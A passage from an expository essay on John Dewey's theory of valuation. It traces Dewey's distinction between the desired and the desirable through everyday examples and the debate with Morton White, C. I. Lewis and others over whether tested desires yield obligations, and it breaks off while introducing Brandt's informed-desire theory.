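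Effort alone does not make a desire, since an animal or a baby can struggle without any idea of a result. Anderson says that Dewey's "desire" is close to what people now call an intention or a plan. A newborn cries from hunger without expecting anything. The child notices that crying brings a feed, and eventually cries in order to get one. It then has an end-in-view, a goal held as a plan for settling a present difficulty, and so has its first desire. Ott's *Value as Practice and the Practice of Value* (2010) describes Dewey as holding that all values start as desires, which people turn into settled practices through reflective criticism. In the terms of *Theory of Valuation*, values start earlier, in impulse and habit, because a desire already contains an idea of what to do and what will follow. Dewey called desire a "union of prizing and appraising".

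If every desire contains some thought about results, the desired cannot simply be whatever people want without thinking. Dewey therefore redrew the contrast between the desired and the desirable. He took the desired to be the want that first arises from a person's existing impulses and habits, and the desirable to be the want that emerges once she has examined what acting on that first want would involve. He thought people look for the desirable because they have learned that acting hastily on unexamined wants often ends badly.

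### The order of an appraisal

One of Anderson's examples shows how a person gets from the first want to the second. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream expresses a liking, and one who says "I like ice cream" reports it. Appraisal begins only when someone asks whether to keep valuing the thing.

Dewey held that valuation in the full sense happens "only when there is something the matter". A woman who eats ice cream whenever she feels like it, unaware that she cannot digest lactose, has no reason to question the habit until she starts having stomach aches. An empty refrigerator would also prompt valuation, since she would have to ask whether ice cream is worth a trip to the shop.

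Next she has to work out what is wrong. She can't identify the cause from the ache alone, and at first she may blame a hurried lunch or a bad week at work. Later she notices that the aches follow ice cream and finds that it causes them. Anderson stresses that people have to diagnose their problems and can get the diagnosis wrong. When a treatment fails, a good doctor may reconsider the diagnosis as well as the medicine. Dewey had made a similar point in 1915 about predicting a comet's return. The observations and calculations are difficult, but he thought the main difficulty was knowing whether one had made the relevant observations and left out the irrelevant ones.

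Once she has a diagnosis, she can imagine what to do. She could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or look for a lactose-free kind. She imagines the consequences of each option. The pills may have side effects, and she would have to remember to take them. The lactose-free ice cream may have no taste. Some of these results attract her and others put her off, so her existing likings guide the appraisal, even though it may end by changing one of them.

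During this comparison she also judges the end she started with. Ordinary ice cream still seems good to her, but when she considers it together with the ache, she judges that it is not really good for her. Dewey's critics have long objected that his method can assess only means. They say that either some final end must come from outside, or people's desires supply the ends and reason works out how to satisfy them. Dewey replied that nobody fully knows what an end is before knowing how to reach it and what will follow.

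Anderson illustrates the reply with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. At first she only asks how to get across. The one log long enough to serve as a bridge is narrow at the end, she has poor balance, and a fall would injure her badly. A hungry-looking bear is also on the far side. She decides she is better off where she is. Asking about the means has changed her mind about the end, because she could have the lake only together with the log and the bear. A critic can say that avoiding injury was her real end all along and that she never questioned it. Dewey's answer, as with the man who chose the concert, is that she took her fear for granted that day but might later decide she is too timid.

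The woman with the stomach aches settles on lactose-free ice cream, because the pills are a nuisance and the substitute, as far as she can tell, tastes just as good. Anderson says her valuing has changed in two ways. It has a different object, and she now understands what she is going after and why. Her end, a pleasant dessert without pain, is new, although one might object that she has only found a better means to an end she already had. Before the aches she disliked pain and liked ice cream, but nothing had made her consider them together.

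Finally, she tests her judgment by eating the substitute. Anderson puts the rough form of a value judgment as "try it, you'll like it", a prediction that can fail. If the substitute disappoints her, she goes back to the other options. If the aches continue, the diagnosis was probably wrong. If the result is good, she knows that the substitute is satisfactory, but not that the pills would have been worse, because she has never tried them. For this reason, and because circumstances change, Dewey held that even the best-confirmed value judgments are provisional. Anderson contrasts this view with theories that define a person's good as what she would want if fully informed.

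### A suit for an interview

A stomach ache is a plain harm that most people would want to avoid. Many choices involve no such harm, and a person has to weigh several good qualities against one another, like the man buying a suit in Dewey's 1915 essay. If he had already decided that only cheapness counted, he would take the cheapest suit. If he learns that a cheap suit is made of shoddy (wool recovered from rags), its cheapness will count for less with him.

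Dewey denied that the man judges the suits by comparing each with an ideal suit in his head. He thought most people change their ideal somewhat when they see what is on offer. He said that a man who could never do this in moral matters would have stopped being a moral agent and become a "reacting machine".

Anderson adds that the man wants the suit for job interviews. As an invented example of the difference this can make, suppose he gives each of two suits a score out of ten for durability, cheapness and style, multiplies each score by the weight he gives that quality, and adds the results. He usually gives durability and cheapness a weight of 0.4 each and style 0.2. Because the suit is for interviews, he lowers durability and cheapness to 0.2 each and raises style to 0.6.

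| (invented numbers) | Durability | Cheapness | Style | Total with habitual weights | Total with interview weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Suit B | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

With his habitual weights, suit A gets 3.6 for durability, 3.2 for cheapness and 0.4 for style, a total of 7.2, which beats suit B by 2.2 points. With the interview weights, suit B wins by 2.4 points, though the unweighted scores of both suits are the same.

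An observer who had correctly worked out the man's habitual weights from his past purchases alone would have predicted suit A with some confidence. When the man bought suit B, the observer might think that he had made a mistake or that his tastes had changed for good. If the observer settled on a lasting change, he would probably be wrong about the next work coat too.

The observer learns little from the purchase even if he knows all the scores. Suppose the man always divides the remaining weight equally between durability and cheapness, and call the weight on style *s*. Suit A then scores 8.5 − 6.5*s* and suit B scores 4 + 5*s*, so they tie when *s* is about 0.39. The observer can infer from the purchase of suit B that the man gave style a weight above 0.39 that day, but not whether it was 0.4 or 0.9, or why the man raised it.

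Dewey's view that reflection forms a preference instead of uncovering one also implies that the man had no ranking of the two suits before he chose. An opponent can say that the man only adds up the weights he already gives to the suits' qualities. Anderson answers that deliberation would then hardly be necessary, because the man could inspect the suits and follow his impulse. This answer is too quick, because a man with fixed weights might still need an hour to find out how well the seams would last.

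A stronger objection is that the man wanted a well-paid job long before he entered the shop. His deeper preferences stayed the same, and he gave style more weight because he believed a stylish suit would help him get the job. If this is right, the observer went wrong because he did not know about the interview. Anyone who knew about it, and knew how much the man wanted the job, could have predicted suit B. The objection succeeds as an account of the numbers above. They show that weights inferred from past purchases may not carry over to a new use, but not that the man had no earlier preference from which the new weights followed.

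Other parts of Anderson's version support Dewey better. The man expects to care more about style once he earns more, so he might spend heavily now on a suit that he will still prize after he gets the job. Or he might reason that he needs the suit only once and that his tastes will later change unpredictably, and so stop counting durability. Both arguments are sensible, and they favour different qualities. To choose between them, he has to decide how far to buy for a future self with other tastes, and whether that self ever exists depends partly on the interview. His earlier choices may never have raised this question. Someone can still insist that he had an answer all along, but would have trouble finding evidence of it from before the choice.

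The appraisal also changes what he likes. After a week of thinking about lapels and first impressions, he may notice a well-cut jacket on a stranger and enjoy its look. Anderson uses the example to question the line between intrinsic and instrumental values. The man can enjoy style for its own sake and also use it to impress an employer. That style might count against him with an employer who dislikes showing off.

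### Phases of one development

If appraisal can change likings in this way, Dewey's 1915 claim that prizing and appraising are "radically different" becomes harder to maintain. In 1944 he published a list of questions, "Some Questions about Value", in which he asked, without answering, whether the difference between valuing directly and evaluating was "a matter of separation or of emphasis". The list prompted a book, *Value* (1949), in which Lepley collected essays by H. D. Aiken, C. E. Ayres, D. H. Parker and others, including Dewey's "The Field of 'Value'".

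In a footnote to that essay, which Eames quotes, Dewey treated the distinction as one of emphasis. He called prizing and appraising phases in a single development, not separate kinds of thing, and admitted having "tended to go too far in the direction of separation". He still thought he had had a good reason, because other philosophers kept attributing to appraisal what is true only of prizing. For example, someone may notice that a liking is neither true nor false and conclude that a judgment about what is worth liking cannot be true or false either. Dewey had once tried to prevent this confusion by separating the two completely, but he now thought it was enough to say which phase one was talking about.

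The correction leaves Dewey's main claim about method in place. In the same essay he maintained that value judgments do not differ in method from the conclusions of astronomy, chemistry or biology. He gave up the idea that appraisal works on a liking not yet influenced by thought. In the ice cream case, the woman first likes ordinary ice cream with little thought, then inquires, and then likes the substitute with more understanding. Her liking for the substitute includes what she found out, and a later appraisal can start from it.

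### Eames's dilemma

Eames doubted that Dewey could say this without creating new problems. Dewey had earlier held that likings and judged values differ in kind, so he had to explain how they could agree. Eames thought the new view could fail in two ways.

Dewey's account could turn value into mere feeling. He held that people directly feel both a liking and the shock that interrupts it, and that even their thinking has a felt side. When the philosopher Philip Rice pressed him on this, Dewey used the example of a toothache. The pain occurs in one person's body, and so does that person's knowledge of it. Eames was not surprised that many readers took Dewey to mean that value is private.

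The theory could instead reduce value to mere thought. Dewey said that ideas give a desire its content, that the inquirer constructs the final judgment, and that things become values only after intelligent inquiry has changed them. If the real value is something a person constructs by thinking, her first enjoyment seems to have no part in it. Eames found nothing in Dewey's statement of the theory that connects the finished idea with anything she actually enjoys.

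Dewey meant the toothache to count against the first reading. The pain happens in one man's body, but a dentist can learn a good deal about it by examining the tooth, sometimes more than the patient knows. An event can occur in one person and still be known by others. The same is true of the ice cream eater's liking, since a doctor could trace her aches to ice cream before she did.

On the second reading, Eames thought that Dewey had the materials for an answer elsewhere in his philosophy but had failed to use them in his theory of value. Eames's proposal combines three principles. First, every experience, including thinking, has a felt quality. Second, whatever a person feels is connected to the conditions that produced it and to what it leads to, and takes its meaning from these connections. Adults teach a child to call certain situations anger, fear or love, and the child learns through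 these words what such situations lead to. Third, the same living creature feels and thinks, so one part of its experience can help shape another. Eames adds that ideas affect the world only through action. Reasoning can give people grounds for doing something, but it cannot by itself establish that anything exists.

The proposal can be applied to the ice cream example. The dessert was connected to the woman's ache before she suspected it. Putting the connection into words gave her an idea she could act on. When she bought a different tub and ate from it, she brought that idea back into contact with things she could taste and feel. The value she had constructed in thought was then tested by how the new ice cream affected her stomach, where the inquiry began.

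This is a good answer to the worry that judged values are disconnected from enjoyment, but it does less to explain why a person should follow her judgment over her liking. Suppose that she still likes ordinary ice cream better but judges the substitute to be the better choice. Her liking and her judgment both have causes and effects within the same continuous life. Eames's principles explain how she could get from one to the other, but a similar chain of causes would connect a sensible judgment with a bad habit that later replaced it. Dewey's reason for trusting the judgment has to come from testing it, by seeing how the options turn out and how she values the results.

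The other half of the dilemma is easier to answer than Eames suggests. It assumes that if likings and judged values differ in kind, the judged value ought to match the earlier liking. Dewey did not need to accept this. The woman's judgment that the substitute is better is a prediction of how she will fare when she eats it. Her past enjoyment of ordinary ice cream is evidence for that prediction, not a standard it has to match.

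### Likings that already contain judgments

Some months later, the woman takes the lactose-free tub from the freezer without a thought for her digestion. This habit is the result of an inquiry she has stopped thinking about. If prizing and appraising are phases of one development, many adult likings will have formed this way. Anderson reports that Dewey thought hardly any adult valuings are as primitive as an infant's. So earlier inquiry had usually shaped the enjoyments that Dewey compared in 1929 to the raw material scientists work on.

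Some of the judgments that form part of a liking come from other people. Eames (1968) pointed out that adults give a small child's random grabbing and pushing away their first meanings by responding to what these lead to. The child's particular fears and loves grow out of this, which helps explain why they vary from culture to culture. A parent who responds selectively to cries, rather than giving in to every one, teaches the child different desires, which already take some account of other people's claims.

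The judgment contained in a liking may be a bad one. Anderson describes how people may come to recoil from a forbidden food. Perhaps a disaster once followed a meal, and the survivors concluded that the gods were angry. Their descendants still avoid the food after everyone has forgotten why, and feel disgust at the thought of it. The disgust is immediate, but it rests on a mistaken theory about the disaster. Other judgments were right when people made them but are now out of date, because habits continue when circumstances change.

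Immediate reactions can also contain judgments that a person would endorse. A sympathetic woman who hears a man laugh at the victims of an earthquake hates it without first checking whether his laughter hurt anybody. A critic can object to Dewey that she condemns the attitude for what it is, whatever it leads to. Dewey can accept that she condemns it directly, but he held that she can judge whether her reaction is justified only by looking at what such attitudes usually lead to. Pleasure in other people's suffering tends to make people cruel, and the man strengthens it in himself by indulging it, even if he harmed no one this time. Those who think such pleasure bad in itself will reply that it would still be bad in a man who never acted on it and never grew any worse. The two sides disagree because Dewey denied that anyone can sensibly judge a trait of character apart from its typical consequences.

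The same behaviour can therefore be strong evidence of worth in one person and weak evidence in another. Anderson compares a connoisseur and a novice who like the same thing. The connoisseur can say what is good about it, and has tried enough similar things to be fairly sure that nothing in it will disappoint later. Dewey called this kind of reasoned liking "taste". The novice may also be right, but largely by luck. Someone who gave their choices equal weight would overlook most of what the connoisseur had learned.

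An onlooker can also make the opposite mistake of treating every liking as an impulse that still needs examining, and so try to correct people who have already examined theirs. The café owner has three regulars who order mint tea every night. One gave up coffee after a month of bad sleep and several attempts at drinking it at different hours. Another grew up in a house where coffee was thought sinful, and has never asked why. The third orders whatever is at the top of the menu. Their receipts are identical, so the owner would have to find out how each of them came to drink mint tea to know how much each order counts as evidence.

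## Does a tested desire become an obligation? The dispute with Morton White

One of the café's three mint-tea drinkers gave up coffee after a month of bad sleep and several attempts to drink it at other hours. Suppose she did this carefully and made no mistake. Dewey would call the tea desirable for her as well as desired. Whether she ought to drink it sounds like a further question, because "ought" implies that she would be failing in some way if she went back to coffee. Dewey wrote in 1929 that a judgment of worth holds by right and not only in fact, which suggests that he thought he had answered this question too. Morton White, an American philosopher trained in logic, argued that he had not in two works published in 1949, the article "Value and Obligation in Dewey and Lewis" and the book *Social Thought in America*.

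### White's argument

Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, argues that White's objection to Dewey was about a definition. Dewey wanted to explain "desirable" in terms that observation can check, and White doubted that any such explanation could preserve the sense in which people ought to desire what is desirable. This objection differs from the one critics often make against naturalists, who treat moral questions as questions about the natural world, that they try to derive an "ought" from an "is". White's argument relies on a comparison with colour.

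1. A thing can look red without being red. It is objectively red if it looks red to people with normal eyes in normal light.
2. Dewey treats "desired" and "desirable" in the same way. A thing can attract someone without being desirable. It is desirable if people desire it under suitable conditions, which for Dewey means after they have found out what it depends on and what it leads to.
3. Dewey also holds that "desirable" means "ought to be desired".
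4. In both cases the same step leads from the first term to the second, namely adding a clause about conditions. If that step produces an "ought" for desire, it should produce one for colour, and "objectively red" should mean "ought to appear red".
5. But it does not mean that, and the suggestion is absurd.
6. So adding a clause about conditions does not produce an "ought". If "desirable" means only "desired under suitable conditions", nobody can infer from it what people ought to desire. If it means "ought to be desired", Dewey has not defined it.

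A woman who buys a scarf that looks brown under a street lamp, and finds the next morning that it is red, has learned how the scarf looks to most people by day. The tea drinker has learned what she wants once she knows how coffee affects her nights. Both have corrected a first impression, but each has learned only how someone responds in certain conditions. Dewey cannot avoid this problem by appealing to "suitable" conditions. If these are simply the conditions in which a person is rested, sober and informed, then "desired under suitable conditions" is still a description. If they are the conditions in which her desires deserve to guide her, the definition already contains the norm that Dewey set out to explain.

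Berlin (1952), reviewing White's book in *The Philosophy of American Social Science*, judged that White refutes Dewey as easily as Moore had disposed of Mill, with a different argument against an opponent "more elusive if only because so much more foggy". Moore charged Mill with overlooking the gap between what people want and what they ought to want, whereas Dewey insisted on that gap, and White asked whether Dewey's account got as far as what people ought to want. Berlin's verdict is too quick, though, because the fourth step holds only if colour and desire are alike in every relevant respect.

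The word "ought" is also ambiguous. An optician who holds up a card and says "this ought to look red to you" is predicting what a healthy eye will see, not imposing a duty. If the patient sees grey, something is wrong with the eye or the light. In this sense "ought to appear red" is not absurd, and Dewey can easily reach the matching claim about desire. When he explains "satisfactory" as "it will do", or when a friend says "you ought to like the mint tea", the speaker predicts a response. If the listener dislikes the tea, the prediction was wrong, but she has done nothing wrong. By contrast, if a man who ought to repay a loan keeps the money, he has done wrong, and the judgment that he ought to repay it is still correct. On White's argument, Dewey can establish the prediction but not the obligation.

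### The defence: Hook, Dewey and Block

Sidney Hook, who had been Dewey's graduate student at Columbia, replied in 1950 with "The Desirable and Emotive in Dewey's Ethics". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sidney Hook*, he held that scientific method can confirm moral statements as objectively true, and he opposed both those who based morality on religion or metaphysics and those who thought that moral statements only express emotion. White's argument threatened this position because, if testing a desire yields only another fact about desire, the "ought" has to come from somewhere else, and feeling is an obvious candidate.

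A defence in Hook's spirit can start from the problem a person is trying to solve. Suppose a theatre dresser needs a red coat for the second act, and two coats look red under the work lamp. Once she finds out which is red in good light, she knows which one she ought to take. The coat's colour gives her a reason to take it because she was already looking for a red coat. The tea drinker likewise had a question, what to drink in the evenings, before she tested anything, and the result answers it. Dewey thinks every appraisal works this way, because people appraise only when something is the matter. So they judge something desirable only while deciding what to do, whereas a scarf can be red even if nobody needs to know its colour.

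This is a good reply to White's fourth step, because it finds a difference between colour and desire that does not depend on the clause about conditions. But it also concedes something to him. The dresser's "ought" came from her task, and finding out the true colour added nothing to it. If the tea drinker's "ought" comes from her question in the same way, then she finds out by testing which drink meets a requirement she already had, rather than turning a desire into a requirement.

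Dewey drafted his own reply, which his editors published only in 1990, thirty-eight years after his death, in volume 17 of his *Later Works*. Sinclair reads it as suggesting that White was right to see the connection between scientific and moral inquiry as normative. If so, Dewey was prepared to accept something close to the conclusion White had presented as absurd. Finding out that the scarf is red settles what a person who has the evidence ought to believe about it, though it does not mean that the scarf ought to look any particular way.

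Comparing desires with beliefs instead of looks helps Dewey a good deal. The look of a scarf under a street lamp does not respond to reasons. The woman may know that the scarf is red and it will still look brown to her, so nobody can sensibly demand that it look otherwise. Beliefs do respond to reasons, and people tell one another what they ought to believe. Desires lie between the two, since some persist whatever a person concludes, like the wish for a nine o'clock coffee, while others change as she learns what they involve, as the suit buyer's liking for style did. It can therefore make sense to say that someone ought to desire a thing, even though it makes no sense to say that a thing ought to look red to her. The absurdity White points out comes from a peculiarity of looks and does not show that norms cannot apply to desire.

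It does not follow that Dewey has found the norm. The woman ought to accept the evidence about the scarf because she is already committed to believing what the evidence supports. Dewey needs a matching commitment for desire, roughly that a person should prefer the want that survives examination to the one that does not, and no list of facts about her wants will include it. White's original argument still stands on this point. He published a rejoinder to Dewey's posthumous reply, *Desire and Desirability* (White, 1996), almost half a century after his first article.

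Irving Block (1963), in *The Desired and the Desirable in Dewey's Ethics*, read Dewey as using "good", "desirable" and "ought to be" as synonyms. On this reading, a thing must be desired to be desirable, but being desired is not enough, and the main task of Dewey's ethics is to find out what else is needed. Dewey therefore did not simply equate the desired with the desirable. But Block's reading makes White's problem harder, because the further condition must now account for "ought" as well as "good", and many good things, perhaps including a second helping of pudding, are not things that anyone ought to bring about.

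The claim that everything desirable is desired also raises a problem, because the spiteful man does not want peace with his neighbour. Dewey can say that he might come to want it through inquiry, much as the woman came to want her five o'clock visits only after she had thought of them. But suppose he inquires and still does not want it. Peace may be desirable anyway, because the neighbour wants it. One person's want would then have to place some demand on another, and Block's formula does not explain how it could.

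### A directive or a duty

Sinclair replies that White looked for a theory Dewey never offered. On this reading, judgments about what to do are "fallible directives" for dealing with problems that disrupt people's activity. They are not moral obligations, and Dewey was not trying to reduce moral words to an approved empirical vocabulary. White assumed that description and prescription are logically separate, but Sinclair thinks Dewey's account of inquiry rules out this separation. This fits Dewey's 1915 essay, where he treated practical judgments as hypotheses. A driver can find out whether "take the second turning" is good advice without anyone first defining "ought" in empirical terms.

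This is a convincing reading of Dewey, and it removes the sixth step of White's argument, where White confronts Dewey with a failed definition. But it creates a serious problem, because directions for reaching an end do not oblige anyone who does not want that end. If all value judgments are directives of this kind, the regular who drifts back to coffee has ignored good advice, and Dewey has so far given no sense in which a person can be bound by an appraisal that he has no interest in making.

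Brand Blanshard, an American philosopher who had been Dewey's pupil and rejected most of his theory, offers a case that challenges this reading. In *Instrumentalism*, a chapter on Dewey's ethics, he describes reading Froude's history of Henry VIII, which defends the king's divorce from Catherine of Aragon, and wondering whether Henry was justified. The question is plainly moral, yet Blanshard has nothing to decide, his habits are not in conflict, and the deed is four centuries old. Dewey held that blame always concerns the future effects of blaming. Blanshard objects that if Henry was guilty, he was guilty when he acted, whether or not later readers considered the question.

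Dewey has a better reply than the one Blanshard attributes to him. Henry had a practical problem, and his judgment about it was well or badly founded at the time. A modern reader can assess that judgment as she would assess a doctor's old prescription, without planning to prescribe anything. But this reply leaves out Catherine. The divorce may have been an excellent solution to Henry's problem and still have wronged her, and whether it did is usually a large part of what people want to know when they ask if he was justified.

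Blanshard's main criticism is of Dewey's test, which counts an end as good if acting on it resolves the conflict that led the person to think. A man who wants to stay in bed but feels that he should get up can end the conflict by getting up, or by deciding to take a holiday and going back to sleep. The philosopher Kierkegaard, torn between his studies and marrying Regina Olsen, never settled his conflict, and Blanshard suggests that the world might have lost his work if he had. Hitler reported in *Mein Kampf* that a "long inner struggle" ended when he came to believe that the Jews were the leaders of Social Democracy, and he acted from then on with terrible singleness of purpose. If unified action after conflict were the mark of goodness, Dewey would have to count this as good, though Blanshard knew that Dewey abhorred everything Hitler stood for.

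Part of this objection fails, because Hitler's conviction rested on false beliefs, and Dewey required an inquirer to find out the truth about conditions and consequences before acting. Dewey also denied that by satisfaction he meant personal relief. When Bertrand Russell raised a similar objection, Dewey answered that he meant satisfying "the conditions prescribed by the problem". He could say the same of the man in bed, who has silenced his doubt about getting up without answering it. Blanshard replies that situations prescribe nothing, since only people make demands, on themselves and on one another, and a situation's demands are a metaphor. He also notes that the 1932 *Ethics* appeals to everyone's desires in the long run, and objects that this replaces the rule of solving each particular problem with a broader rule that Dewey never states clearly. Blanshard is right about this. A persecutor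 who held no false beliefs about his victims and felt no inner conflict would pass a test that asked only whether his own problem was solved. To condemn him, Dewey has to say that the victims' problems are part of the situation whether or not the persecutor cares about them.

### Attitudes and facts

If facts about tested desires do not add up to an "ought", the missing element may not be a fact. Charles Stevenson, whose essays on the subject are collected in *Facts and Values* (1963), held that moral words express attitudes as well as beliefs. Someone who calls mint tea desirable conveys beliefs about sleep, but also favours the tea and invites the hearer to favour it too. Two friends may therefore agree on every fact about coffee and still disagree, because one of them would rather have long evenings than good mornings. On this view White's gap is real, and the speaker's attitude fills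 it. Dewey would reply that attitudes have grounds and change when people learn what they involve. That is true, and Stevenson did not deny it, but the two friends might still never agree. Dewey can, however, explain why judgments move people to act without making an attitude part of the meaning of "desirable". Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, points out that the trouble which made a person deliberate also gives her a motive to act on the solution. The tea drinker, for example, wanted to sleep before she worked out how. Stevenson can accept this explanation and still maintain that a listener who sleeps well has been given no reason to change his habits.

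Hilary Putnam, a Harvard philosopher who counted Dewey among his main influences, denied that facts and values are sharply separate. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), he attacks the idea that statements of fact can be objectively true and warranted while value judgments are subjective. Some of his examples are words such as "cruel", which can be used to report what a ruler did or to condemn it. Nobody can apply such a word correctly without understanding the evaluation, so it does not split into a neutral description and a separate attitude. Scientists also make evaluations when they choose between theories, partly by judging which is more coherent, plausible or simple. Putnam follows Dewey in holding that people arrive at objective values by criticising the valuations they already have. This is a strong defence against anyone who thinks that value judgments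 cannot be reasonable. It bears less directly on White, who could accept the point about cruelty and still ask why the clause "under suitable conditions" should turn "desired" into "ought to be desired". Putnam shows that a description can carry a norm when the speaker's concepts already contain one, but Dewey's "desired" was supposed to be a plain fact.

### C. I. Lewis: value is empirical, obligation is not

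Clarence Irving Lewis, the other philosopher in White's title, had drawn the distinction between the good and the right that Dewey blurred. Lewis, a Harvard logician and pragmatist, held in 1946 that judgments of value are ordinary empirical knowledge, but that what is right and just "can never be determined by empirical facts alone". Sánchez García (2017), in *A review of Morton White's criticisms concerning Clarence Irving Lewis' theory*, sets out his reasons. "Good" and "bad" apply to almost anything, while "right" and "wrong" apply only to decisions and deliberate acts. A storm, for example, can be bad for a voyage but not wrong. What is good attracts people, whereas what is right commands them and calls for justification. Lewis held that an act is right because of the good it aims at, but he insisted on distinguishing the two before connecting them. White thought Lewis's view was an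 advance on Dewey's.

He also thought it ruined Lewis's theory of knowledge. Lewis recognised only empirical knowledge and knowledge of analytic truths, which depend on relations between meanings, as "bachelors are unmarried" does. If statements about obligation are not empirical, either all the true ones are analytic or they are not knowledge at all. The second option would commit Lewis to a view of ethics like Ayer's, which he rejected. White concluded that pragmatists agree about values but not about obligation, and that pragmatism "is without a solution of the fundamental problem of ethics".

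Sánchez García answers that White dropped the word "alone". Lewis said that empirical facts do not settle questions of right by themselves, not that they are irrelevant. Suppose a nurse believes that one ought not to give a patient a drug that will harm him, and learns that a particular drug will harm her patient. She needs both the principle and the fact to conclude that she ought not to give it. White was therefore wrong, or at least misleading, to call such conclusions "not empirical".

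The same dilemma, however, applies to the principle. Sánchez García accepts that it is analytic in Lewis's unusual sense. For Lewis, principles that people hold independently of particular experiences are attitudes "in some sense freely taken". People adopt them in the light of past experience and give them up if they prove useless, but no single experience can show them to be false. On this account, a principle of obligation is the best of our value judgments, which we have decided to treat as a rule. This avoids the charge that obligations are merely a matter of vocabulary, but it is unclear what someone who has never adopted the rule gets wrong. He may find a different rule more useful for his purposes, as the spiteful man surely would.

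White's dilemma depends on the analytic-synthetic distinction, but at about the same time, in *The Analytic and the Synthetic*, he called that distinction "an untenable dualism" and expressed sympathy with Dewey's long campaign against dualisms. This does not undermine the dilemma, because he was holding Lewis to Lewis's own terms. However, White could not rule out a Deweyan answer merely because it fits neither category.

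Lewis replied to his critics in a 1949 lecture at Swarthmore College, which was not published until 1969. He began from the pragmatist thesis that thinking is a way of acting. There are right and wrong ways to think, as anyone who argues has to accept, and a person ought to believe what she has good grounds to believe. Someone who accepts norms for thinking but denies that there are any for other kinds of action exempts those actions without a reason. Lewis found it strange that admirers of science say that judgments of right and wrong rest only on feeling, since scientists' conclusions also depend on norms that no observation can establish. According to Sánchez García, White ignored this reply, even in his last paper on the subject.

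*Peirce's Summum Bonum and the Ethical Views of C. I. Lewis* (White, 1999) deals with a different suggestion. Lewis had written to White that he might repair his own ethics by borrowing from Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, who took the highest good to be the process by which the universe becomes more orderly. White objected that only observation could establish that the universe is becoming more orderly. If an act were obligatory because it contributed to that process, empirical facts would determine obligation, which Lewis had always denied. White's objection is sound against that repair, but the Swarthmore argument does not depend on it.

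### What would make the result binding

The Swarthmore argument helps Dewey more than anything else in the exchange, although Lewis did not offer it on his behalf. It does not refute White's sixth step, since nobody has shown how to define an "ought" in terms of facts about desire. But it suggests that Dewey does not need such a definition. Anyone who asks a question and wants a true answer has already accepted the rule "believe what the evidence supports", so a scientist brings that rule to her observations rather than deriving it from them. Dewey can say the same about appraisal. The tea drinker could not seriously ask what was worth drinking and then treat what she found out about her nights as irrelevant to the answer.

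Without such a rule, appraisal yields only forecasts, and a forecast of later liking can come true for the wrong reason. Suppose a doctor offers the tea drinker a pill that will make her content to sleep badly. She would take it, drink her coffee, and have no regrets. The prediction "you will be satisfied" would be correct, and if desirability were predicted satisfaction, the pill would be as good as the tea and less trouble. Most people would hesitate, and Dewey gives them a reason. In 1932 he said that approving a liking involves asking which wants one is willing to have. Before taking the pill, the woman can ask this about the contentment it would produce. Her later satisfaction is part of the evidence, but it need not settle whether the pill is desirable.

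On this basis, Dewey can call her conclusion binding in a limited sense. She has recognised a problem and examined the options, and the examination favours one of them. If she then goes back to coffee only because she feels like it, she fails by a standard she adopted when she started to inquire. The conclusion binds her only until new facts overturn it, as new evidence can overturn a belief she was right to hold. She may still fail to act on it. Welchman reports that Dewey knew how often people "hoist the banner of the ideal" and then march wherever circumstances reward them. Treating the conclusion as only a forecast would not explain why this is a failing.

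Obligations to other people need more than this. Welchman's example of a moral judgment is a mariner who sees a storm ahead and has a choice of three ports. One is the safest but would delay the voyage for a long time. Another is less safe but less costly. The third is his home port, where the crew could see their families. He compares the three, and if he has time he may ask what his preferences reveal about his character and whether he would like that character to grow stronger. Welchman says that moral judgments, for Dewey, are practical judgments that take account of such effects on the person who acts. If we add to Welchman's example that the mariner has promised the crew to be home by Sunday, he could examine his wants and character carefully and still miss what he owes them, because the obligation doesn't depend on what he wants or what sort of man he hopes to become.

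Dewey had an account of this, though White's argument about the word "desirable" does not address it. In a 1930 lecture and again in the 1932 *Ethics*, he gave the idea of right a source separate from the idea of good. People who live together make claims on one another, as parents and children, friends, or buyers and sellers do, and a person experiences these claims as demands, not as objects he might find attractive. Dewey did not think every demand is justified. Roughly, he held that people can challenge a demand by asking whether it serves a good that the person who has to meet it can share. This account supplies what was missing from the case of Henry VIII, since Catherine had a claim on him that his own problem did not include. It also gives Dewey an answer to Blanshard's remark that only people make demands, because the demands in his account come from people.

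White could still object that the crew's demands are only facts, and that no number of such facts yields the conclusion that the mariner ought to comply. Dewey has to grant this, and he should say that the inquirer brings to the inquiry a commitment to give other people's claims some weight, just as he brings a commitment to evidence. A child probably acquires this commitment while learning to want things, since, as Welchman explains, the customs and attitudes of the people around it shape its desires from the first. People can examine the commitment as they examine their likings, by seeing what becomes of them and their neighbours when they honour it and when they do not, though they cannot suspend all their commitments at once and rebuild them from observation. On this view, inquiry corrects and sometimes extends the obligations that people already recognise, but it does not create the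 first one. The argument therefore does not apply to someone who recognises no claims except his own. Dewey can show him what his conduct does to others and to himself, but if he is unmoved, neither Dewey nor Lewis has a further fact to offer him.

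## What a fully informed person would want, 1979 to 1995

Even someone who recognises no claims except his own can be wrong about what is good for him. Philosophers who wanted to explain value in terms of desire could therefore set obligation aside and ask what makes a thing good for a particular person. From the late 1970s, several answered that a thing is good for someone because she would want it if she were well enough informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples in which a person's actual wants don't match what is good for them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone who has never tasted pineapple does not want any, though he would love it.

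Mill treated desire as evidence of worth. The philosophers who defend this view usually make the stronger claim that worth consists in informed desire. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on such theories, treats the word "because" as essential to their claim that a thing is valuable to a person because her idealised attitudes favour it.

### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, set out an influential version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He held that rational desires are those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" or be produced by it. In this procedure, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, without being influenced by rewards, loaded language or an adviser's prestige. The woman in the café would picture herself awake at three in the morning each time she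 was about to order coffee. If her desire for coffee faded after enough repetition, it was irrational.

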